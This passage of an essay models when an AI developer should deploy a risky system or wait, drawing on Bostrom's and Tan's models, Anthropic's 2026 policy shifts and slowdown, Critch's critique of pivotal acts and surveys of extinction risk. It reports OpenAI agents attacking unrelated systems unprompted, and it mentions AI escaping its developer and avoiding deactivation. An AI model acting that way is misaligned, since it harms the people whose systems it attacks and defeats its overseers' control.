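If the odds of success rise at 10% a year, the chance of success grows by about 0.29 percentage points a year, or 9.7% of its current size. A hazard of about 0.097, or roughly a 9% chance of catastrophe within the year, would be enough to justify deploying now.

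After a year, the first colleague expects a success chance of about 12% and the second expects 3.3%. The estimates differ because a tenth of a 97% risk is much larger than a tenth of odds of 1 to 32. In general, the two critical hazards differ by a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success. The factor is about 1.1 for a system with a 90% chance of success, 2 for a 50% system, and 33 for a 3% system.

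The next table shows the best plan on each assumption, for a developer who starts at 3% and faces a constant hazard.

| Hazard per year | If failure risk falls 10% a year | If odds of success rise 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wait 10.7 years; 39% overall survival | Wait 34.8 years; 8.8% |
| 0.1 | Wait 6.6 years; 26% | Deploy now; 3% |
| 0.2 | Wait 3.8 years; 16% | Deploy now; 3% |
| 1 | Wait 8 months; 4.8% | Deploy now; 3% |

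At a hazard of 0.1, the two colleagues agree about today's system and the danger of waiting, but one would deploy immediately, while the other thinks that would give up most of a 26% chance.

Which assumption is better depends on why the system is likely to fail. Suppose it works only if the developer has solved five separate problems, and each solution has an even chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is about 3%. If a year's work settles one of the problems, the chance doubles to about 6%. That gain of about 3 points is far less than the 9.7 points expected if the failure risk fell by a tenth, because an error in any of the other four solutions can still kill everyone. If the developer instead faces one problem with many possible causes, and each year's work rules out a tenth of them, the failure risk does fall by a tenth.

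Expecting doom for many independent reasons, as Yudkowsky does in *AGI Ruin*, is closer to the five-problem case. Progress then looks slow at first, which strengthens the argument for an early long shot. Yudkowsky's conjecture that a developer who gets below near-certain doom could soon get the risk below 5% weakens that argument. If he is right, the chance of success would rise faster than under either of the two assumptions, and a developer with a 3% chance of success should almost always keep working.

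### How long Bostrom's models recommend waiting

Bostrom turns his go/no-go comparison into a timing model by assuming that the risk of failure falls by a fixed fraction each year. People die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year before a successful launch and 1 in 1,400 afterwards. If *f* is the starting risk of failure, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the death rates before and after launch, life expectancy is highest with a delay of

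(1/*r*) × ln[*f*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. (If safety never improves, *r* is zero and the formula does not apply, so the go/no-go rule applies instead.) The outer columns below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with one correction, and the middle column applies the formula to the long shot.

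| Yearly fall in failure risk | Starting risk 95% | Starting risk 97% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 16.9 years | 37.8 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 31 years | 33.5 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 15.5 years | 15.7 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 4.8 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

The 31 years in the 1% row is a corrected figure. The published table has 14.3 years, which does not fit the formula and is the same value given for a starting risk of 80%.

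Haggstrom complains that launching immediately is sometimes the best option in Bostrom's model even with a 95% risk of doom. In this table, that happens only if safety work achieves nothing. At a 97% risk, even progress of 0.1% a year makes it better to wait nearly 38 years. With progress of 10% a year, the developer should wait almost 16 years, by which time the chance of success would be about 81%. Life expectancy under that plan is about 780 years, compared with 42 for launching today with a 3% chance of success. The long shot looked worthwhile in the go/no-go model because the only alternative was never to launch.

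Bostrom tries several other assumptions, and for very risky systems they make little difference as long as safety improves by 10% a year. With starting risks of 95% to 99%, the best delay is 17 to 18 years if people discount the future at 3% a year. Adding the assumption that life after the launch is twice as good shortens the delay to about 13 years, and adding diminishing value for extra years of life makes it 14. These assumptions matter much more when safety improves slowly. If it improves by 0.1% a year and the starting risk is 95%, discounting alone lengthens the delay from 17 years to 784. No developer could plan that far ahead, so the figure is best read as advice not to launch.

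These delays rest on two assumptions that a pessimist may reject. The first is that the hazard is the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year, with no special allowance for a rival's AI. Bostrom's formula would shorten the 16-year delay to less than 7 years if the hazard were 10% a year, and to about 8 months if it were 100% a year. The second is that failure risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. If the odds of success rose by about 10% a year instead, progress would be slow at the start and the best delay in Bostrom's setting would be more than 40 years. Slower progress lengthens the delay here because the hazard is low enough to make waiting worthwhile. In Binder's model, with a hazard of 10% a year, slower progress made the developer deploy immediately.

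Bostrom thinks the pace of safety work will probably change over time. Before a dangerous system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess at what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, and after that a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. In this version of the model, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before fully deploying it.

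A developer considering a long shot already has the system, so it would be launching just as the most productive period of safety work began. Whether it can wait even a few months depends on its rivals. Bostrom favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, and he estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead. At a hazard of 1 a year, humanity has a 78% chance of surviving a three-month pause. The pause is worth it if it raises the developer's chance of success from 3% to more than 3.9%.

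## What has to be counted in the chance of surviving by waiting?

When a developer puts baseline survival (*w*) at 1% or 5%, that one number combines several forecasts, and some of them are about politics. If the developer waits, governments and companies might agree on a coordinated halt, or the race to build more powerful AI might continue. Let *h* be the chance that a halt holds (the letter no longer stands for the hazard), *a* the chance of survival if it holds, and *b* the chance of survival if the race continues. Then

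*w* = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 1%. If *h* is 2%, *w* is about 2.2%, and a long shot with a 3% chance of success is better than waiting. If *h* is 5%, *w* is about 4%, and waiting is better. The two options are equally good when *h* is about 3.4%. Two people could agree on every technical question about AI, and agree that a halt is very unlikely, but reach opposite conclusions because one puts the chance of a halt at 2% and the other at 5%.

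Politics has this much influence because survival is much more likely with a halt than without one. Each percentage point of *h* adds 0.59 points to *w*. With these values, the baseline is 1% only if a halt is impossible, about 5% if *h* is 7%, and about 10% if *h* is 15%.

### What counts as a halt that holds

A halt counts as holding only if it is permanent or lasts until people know how to build powerful AI safely. An agreement that collapses after two years counts as part of the continuing race, though it may improve the odds of surviving that race. Even a halt that holds does not guarantee survival, so *a* is 60% here rather than 100%. Developers might end the halt because they wrongly believe they have solved alignment, or some other catastrophe might strike in the meantime. The other term, *b*, covers every way of surviving without a halt that holds, including cases where a rival is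 careful or lucky, or where the same developer launches later.

The break-even value of *h* is (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). The table gives it for a *d* of 3%.

| Survival if the race continues (*b*) | *a* = 30% | *a* = 60% | *a* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 2% | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 3% or more | Wait at any *h* | Wait at any *h* | Wait at any *h* |

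Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of survival even if the race continues has no reason to take this long shot, however unlikely they think politicians are to halt the race. For anyone who puts the chance of survival in a continued race below 3%, the decision depends on how likely a halt is.

Someone who is unsure of *h* should use its mean, as with *w*. If a person is 90% confident that *h* is 1% but allows a 10% chance that it is 30%, the mean is 3.9% and they should wait.

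### The proposal for a global ban

The best-known call for a halt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, with international control over the advanced chips needed to build it. The ban's worldwide scope follows from Yudkowsky's older claim that restraint by the large developers alone would only gain time.

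Someone who calls for a ban must think that *a* is well above *b*, so that raising the chance of a halt is worth the effort. They don't have to think that *h* is high, and may even expect their campaign to fail. If *a* is 60% and *b* is 1%, a campaign that raised *h* by one percentage point would save about 47 million lives in expectation.

*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. But an American law would not bind developers elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that such a law has a 20% chance of passing, that other countries with advanced AI then have a 30% chance of joining, and that the resulting ban has a 50% chance of lasting. If this is the only route to a halt, *h* is 3%, and the long shot is slightly better than waiting. Raising the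 last figure from 50% to 60% makes *h* 3.6% and waiting the better choice, but nobody can estimate the chance that a treaty that does not yet exist will last to within ten percentage points.

### "Others will build it anyway"

The usual reason for a low *h* is that rivals will carry on whatever any one developer does. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The new policy dropped a pledge that, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would have required the company to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

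Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "collective action problem". The total risk depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the world could become less safe. In that case the least careful companies would determine how fast everyone moves, and more careful ones would no longer be able to carry out safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In remarks quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a political climate that had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety.

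The pledge may never have been as firm as it sounded. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

This reasoning is about one company stopping alone, not a coordinated halt. If Anthropic is right, a lone pause by a careful developer could lower *b*, because careless developers would then lead. That is a reason to keep developing AI, but not to launch a system that will probably kill everyone, since a developer that keeps working without launching is still waiting.

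The same document describes when Anthropic would hold back. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its serious competitors can make such an argument and it cannot yet match them. Companies might all hold back if each made promises like these and could check on the others. Without that assurance, each can justify continuing by pointing to the others, and everyone's expectation that *h* will stay low helps keep it low.

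### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

One might expect developers to stop if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of a race between two developers to explain why they might not. The first to launch pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* its system is aligned and it wins a prize *G*. Otherwise everyone suffers a loss *D*, to which Tan gives a monetary value. Time spent on safety research raises *p*, but both developers have the same *p* at the moment of launch. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, then

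payoff from launching first = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

payoff from letting the rival launch = −(1 − *p*)*D*

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, because it falls on the developer that held back as well as the one that launched. That term cancels when a developer compares the two, so launching first is better whenever *pG* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

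Suppose a system has a 3% chance of success, a launch cost of 1, a prize of 1,000 for success, and a loss of 1,000 from catastrophe. Launching first has an expected payoff of 30 − 970 − 1, or −941. Letting the rival launch has an expected payoff of −970. Each developer therefore prefers to launch, although both would be far better off if neither did. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes over which developers race despite expecting a loss. Here it runs from about 33 to about 32,400. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because a loss ten times larger raises the upper limit to about 323,000 and leaves the lower limit at about 33.

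The cancellation depends on the assumption in Tan's model that if a developer holds back, its rival will launch an equally dangerous system. Humanity's chance of survival is then *p* either way, so in the terms used here, *w* equals *d* and *h* is zero. That leaves the prize as the only reason to choose one option over the other.

A small change to the model brings the catastrophe back. Suppose that if one developer holds back, there is a chance *h* that the other does too, and that both then gain and lose nothing. Launching is now better only if

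*pG* − *I* > *h*(1 − *p*)*D*

With the numbers above, this requires *h* to be below about 3%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, *h* must be below 0.3%. A greater danger here makes developers more cautious, as one would expect, because holding back has some chance of preventing it. When *h* is 100%, the formula becomes Tan's for a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue.

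Tan's result therefore describes what follows if a halt is impossible, but cannot show that a halt is impossible. Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. In their model the players can still choose whether to race, whereas Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that each player expects the other to continue.

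*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption. It argues that no actor is guaranteed to race, that opponents are much less likely to race against someone who refrains, and that the US and China were not then in a race to AGI. An actor who assumes a race is inevitable may therefore start one.

The model becomes more like the long shot when a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's. Launching first then has an added benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If a developer puts its own chance at 3% and its rival's at 1%, which is *w* here, the premium in the example above is 20. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI can have the strongest reason to launch it. Tan calls this a trap because more than one developer can believe that its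 own system is the safer one.

Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. One alternative is to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive 49.97% of it to keep both developers from launching before the expected benefits outweighed the harm to the two of them together. Another is to make each developer put down a deposit that it loses if it launches without a safety certificate, but the ideal deposit is twice the cost of global ruin, which Tan acknowledges nobody could pay. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the surplus from the race to pay for safety research. Nobody has tried any of these on AI developers.

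Monitoring would help early in a race. A leader that can see its rivals are far behind has time to be careful, much as Anthropic promises to be. Tan expects this benefit to disappear near the end, when a developer that sees its rival about to finish may launch an unsafe system in self-defence. If so, a halt would be least likely when a long shot first becomes possible.

### What happened when developers tried to slow down

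Events in late 2026 gave the first real evidence about whether leading developers would slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had two new reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task without being told to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

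His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed it. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reassure someone who fears that an AI could escape from the company building it.

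On 30 November, Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model. Smaller research projects continued. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on security. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the six weeks "very substantial". On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

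These events count against the claim that no leading developer will ever slow down while its rivals continue. Anthropic did so nine months after dropping its pledge. But the delay was six weeks, and a halt would have to last for years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His view is evidence against a high *h*, even though he is the executive who has argued most prominently for slowing down. But he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

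The laws proposed by Anthropic's CEO come closer to a halt than the company's training delay does. Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), reports that he wants authorities to be able to block the training or use of models that fall short of safety standards. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend, before a much more capable model helps to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. The laws were still only proposals in early December, but if governments passed them and set standards that no developer could meet, the result would be a halt in practice.

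Support from governments was much weaker. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It could help both sides manage an accident and might build some trust, but it doesn't require either country to give up any AI development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei's own conditions make agreement harder. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips.

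The clearest effect of these events is on a possibility that the formula for *w* leaves out, a race that continues at a slower pace. Suppose a halt has a 1% chance of holding, a lasting slowdown has a 40% chance, and survival under a slowdown is 5%. With the other values as before, *w* is

1% × 60% + 40% × 5% + 59% × 1% = 3.2%

This is just enough to make waiting better than the long shot, although the chance of a halt is well below the earlier break-even point. Without the slowdown, *w* would be only 1.6%. Someone who is sure governments will never agree to stop still has to estimate how much safer a slower race would be.

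Weak evidence about politics can matter too. If a person starts with an *h* of 2%, events need only be about 1.7 times as likely in a world heading for a lasting halt as in one that is not to raise *h* past 3.4%. The company delays and the hotline might be enough on their own. Trump's refusal and Amodei's opposition to a pause point the other way, and a reasonable person could conclude that the year's events cancel out.

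### How a developer's own plans change the baseline

So far *w* has looked like a fact about the world that a developer estimates before choosing. Amodei objects to thinking about AI in general this way, as if we were "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the chance depends on what developers do. His critics use the same point against him. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces other companies to pursue it too.

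The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made a related argument about pivotal acts in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepted the usual premises about the danger from rival projects, but denied that the first project to build a safe AGI should therefore plan to shut down the rest by force. He argued that the project could show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders well before it had AGI, and that they could then help bring in regulation.

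Critch thought that intending a pivotal act would do harm even before anyone attempted it. Employees leave and talk, so rivals would learn that the project was willing to invade their property and destroy their hardware. Those rivals would become more afraid, take more risks and try harder to win. Other institutions would be reluctant to cooperate. Inside the project, people would distrust colleagues who had doubts, and once they had a powerful system they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Critch thought that humanity should develop ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AGI developers being the ones who planned to use them.

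In the formula, such a plan lowers *h* and perhaps *b*. Suppose the chance of a halt is 5%, so *w* is about 4%. A developer decides to prepare a long shot with a 3% chance of survival in case it is needed, the plan leaks, and the chance of a halt falls to 3%. Now *w* is about 2.8%, so the long shot has become the better option. The developer's calculation at that point is correct, but people had a better chance of survival before it made the plan. A developer deciding whether to prepare a long shot should compare the 3% with the 4% chance it would have had without preparing.

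One critic in the online discussion accepted that the intention would cause problems but thought they were minor. The critic thought a project acting alone was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than an attempt to get the world's major governments to act together, and cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though people understand plagues and far less money is at stake than in AI. Yudkowsky likewise challenged Critch to get that research banned before attempting something harder. Critch replied that the critic was weighing the act but ignoring the effects of intending it. About a year later, the critic conceded that the world had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work and that the original comment deserved somewhat less credit as a forecast.

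Other replies weakened Critch's argument. One person thought a rival's secret intentions would hardly add to the many reasons companies already had to race. If that is right, the plan lowers *h* by much less than two points. Another suggested the analogy with gain-of-function research might fail, because states would see an AI able to overthrow a government as a threat to themselves. If so, *h* is higher than the history of virus research implies, and there is more to lose by frightening people.

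A further objection was about *d*. After destroying the world's GPUs, the project would have every government as its enemy, and those governments could rebuild their chip factories. To make the effect last, the project would need an AI able to defeat or control them all, which might be almost as hard to align as one that did what was best. Comparing a halt's poor political prospects with only the technical prospects of a pivotal act ignores the political problems the act would create.

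Several people agreed that the real dispute was over how far anyone can persuade governments and international bodies. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another thought many supporters of pivotal acts also expected them to fail, but had even less faith in regulation. On that view, the two sides are comparing two small probabilities, and neither side gave a number for either.

One participant proposed, as a compromise, that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team that found itself with the necessary AI should use it. A team that was not sure its AI was aligned would compare the risk of acting now with the risk that someone else would build an unaligned AI during a delay. This compromise avoids some of the harm that Critch described only if rivals do not treat a widely shared rule about using such an AI as a plan to use it. If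 they do, each team that approves of the rule gives the others a reason to hurry.

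## How far off can estimates of near-zero survival be?

An error of a few percentage points in baseline survival (*w*) can change whether a 3% long shot is worth taking, and published estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more. Some forecasters put the chance of extinction this century below 1% and others think it almost certain, though they are often estimating different outcomes.

### Published estimates and the questions behind them

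The people most likely to consider a long shot rarely publish a numerical estimate of survival. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which he calls all three of them "very pessimistic". But he says he detests the "P(doom)" meme and would rather discuss what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods.

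Researchers at AI companies have been more specific. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, shared Coxon's concern and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70%.

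Irving gave his figure in a series of interviews filmed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another participant, said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

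AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed a wider group, polling AI researchers four times since 2016 and publishing its latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the method. In December 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. About a quarter gave 25% or more. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

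The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how to make forecasts more accurate. It recruits panels of experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. FRI also runs a continuing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a survey from May and June 2026.

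| Who | Outcome | Time frame | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | None stated | None stated | 10% |
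| Experts, FRI 2026 | Death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress | 2% |
| Experts, FRI 2026 | Death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% |
| AI experts, FRI 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None stated | 3% |
| Superforecasters, FRI 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | None stated | 0.38% |

The group figures are medians, and the 2022 figures are from answers given at the end of the tournament. None of the figures in the table is an estimate of doom in the sense of 1 − *w*.

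People could permanently lose control of their future and still be alive, so a researcher who answered 10% to AI Impacts' question thinks the chance of survival is at least 90%. Most of humanity could also survive the catastrophe in FRI's 2026 question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, uses a still looser definition, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions this result just after reporting that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, sees a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, although the two figures describe very different events.

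Time frames matter just as much. Williams's estimate implies a 30% chance of surviving three years of unrestrained development, ten times the long shot's 3% chance of success. If the same hazard continued for nine years, the chance of surviving all nine would be 30% × 30% × 30%, or 2.7%, and the long shot would be slightly better. The three-year figure alone is therefore not enough to determine which option he should prefer.

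FRI brought together 22 people, about 11 from each side of the debate over AI risk, in a project that its research director, Ezra Karger, described in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024). The concerned group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When FRI asked about the next thousand years, and added disasters that kill at least half of humanity and leave people much worse off, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of the apparent 250-fold disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about when the harm would happen.

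A developer considering a long shot needs both *w* and *d*, the chance that deployment succeeds, but none of these surveys asked for either. Williams's condition comes closest, because it describes a race that continues without a slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's condition concerns the speed of AI progress, which depends on many developers. The institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds that one of them would by 2030. Blocking a single release is far easier than sustaining a halt, so the answer is weak evidence about *w*.

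### Wording, audiences and arguments

Small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap in the 2023 survey, of more than 69 years.

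These questions were about dates, but critics have also objected to the wording of the extinction question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that this wording encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticism of the survey series in general and argues that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings.

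Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event. The median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the organisers had added a remark about "unimpeded" AI progress to the question, so the gap has several possible causes.

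AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament still disagreed widely after hearing each other's arguments. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger warned that events in the news may have caused some of the change, and concluded that persuasion was "largely a wash".

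Participants in the smaller project spent more time on it, roughly 50 to 100 hours, and Karger thought they understood each other's arguments well by the end. FRI also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that might bring the two sides together. On average, the best of these would close only about one point of the 25-point gap. If an independent body found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation, the sceptics would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance.

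Even the concerned group gave a 75% chance of avoiding extinction by 2100. Only a small minority hold baselines of 1%, 5% or 10%, and anyone with these panels' typical views would reject a 3% long shot without needing precise figures. The minority could still be right, since most respondents have spent far less time on alignment than Yudkowsky has. But intelligent people who know the arguments can differ by factors of ten or more, and none of them has a method that reliably convinces the others.

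### Percentages or "1 in X"

Karger's team at FRI recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, between the answers of the superforecasters and the experts. The team then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events and their actual probabilities for comparison. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million.

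The first answer is about 600,000 times the second, though nobody had given these people new information about AI. Karger suspects that many people who write down a very small probability do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He also told Rodriguez and Harris about a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%.

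The lower number isn't necessarily more accurate. When FRI removed the rarest events from its list of examples, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have been using it to mean "very unlikely", much as others use 1% or 2% on a percentage scale. FRI also introduced the examples and the new answer format together, so the result doesn't show how much difference the format alone would make.

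Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. In an online discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a member of FRI's staff argued that most experts had already formed a view and that superforecasters were more comfortable with probabilities. Another participant agreed, but pointed out that even a much weaker effect would be large. If it were a thousand times weaker for superforecasters, it could still lower their answers by a factor of about a thousand. If it were a hundred times weaker for experts, it could still lower theirs by a factor of about ten thousand. Applied to the final answers in the tournament, those factors would give 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for AI experts, so the experts would be the less worried group. At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the experiment on either group.

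None of these results concern people who think survival is unlikely, either. A pessimist who says "1%" may have a considered estimate that differs from 0.1% and 5%, or may just mean "almost none". One way to find out would be to ask for both *w* and *d* in each format. If switching formats changed both by the same proportion, the choice between waiting and deploying would not be affected. But if a developer gave 5% for *w* and 3% for *d* in percentages, then 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 when choosing from a list of odds, the first pair would favour waiting and the second would favour deploying. The developer would then have no stable opinion on whether to deploy.

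### Accuracy below 5%

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises research in which people tended to overestimate the chance of rare events and to avoid answers close to 0 or 1. Part of the reason is what Baron and colleagues called an end-of-scale effect. Answers near zero have more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors raise the average answer.

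A pessimist considers survival a rare event, so this evidence suggests that an estimate of 1% for *w* is more likely to be too high than too low. But the same tendency would inflate a small *d*, and someone who is overconfident about doom will make the opposite error. A developer therefore can't use general findings about calibration to decide which way to adjust the comparison.

Some evidence suggests that fine distinctions between small probabilities can be useful. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tries to forecast mass atrocities, quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers on a study of geopolitical forecasts. Replacing exact percentages with words or a few broad categories made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said precision helped especially with very rare events. Someone who says 1% instead of 5% on such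 questions may well have good reason to. But geopolitical forecasters can learn from hundreds of questions whose answers later become known, and nobody has had that practice with human survival.

Even with such practice, it takes a long record to tell 1% from 3%. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 separate predictions at 1%. If each event has a 1% chance, three or more will happen about 8% of the time. If each has a 3% chance, at most one will happen about 19% of the time. A hundred predictions are therefore often too few to distinguish the two rates, and an estimate of *w* concerns only one event.

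Researchers can find out which ways of asking work best on questions with known answers, such as Karger's example of the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running such an experiment, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers at low probabilities. Applying those results to extinction would still be a leap, because a forecaster can look for past deaths from lightning but not for past extinctions of humanity. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* treats the choice of format and scoring rule as an open challenge, along with the problem of rewarding honest answers, which is hard because a forecaster who correctly predicts human extinction can't collect a prize.

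### How multiplying steps makes a number small

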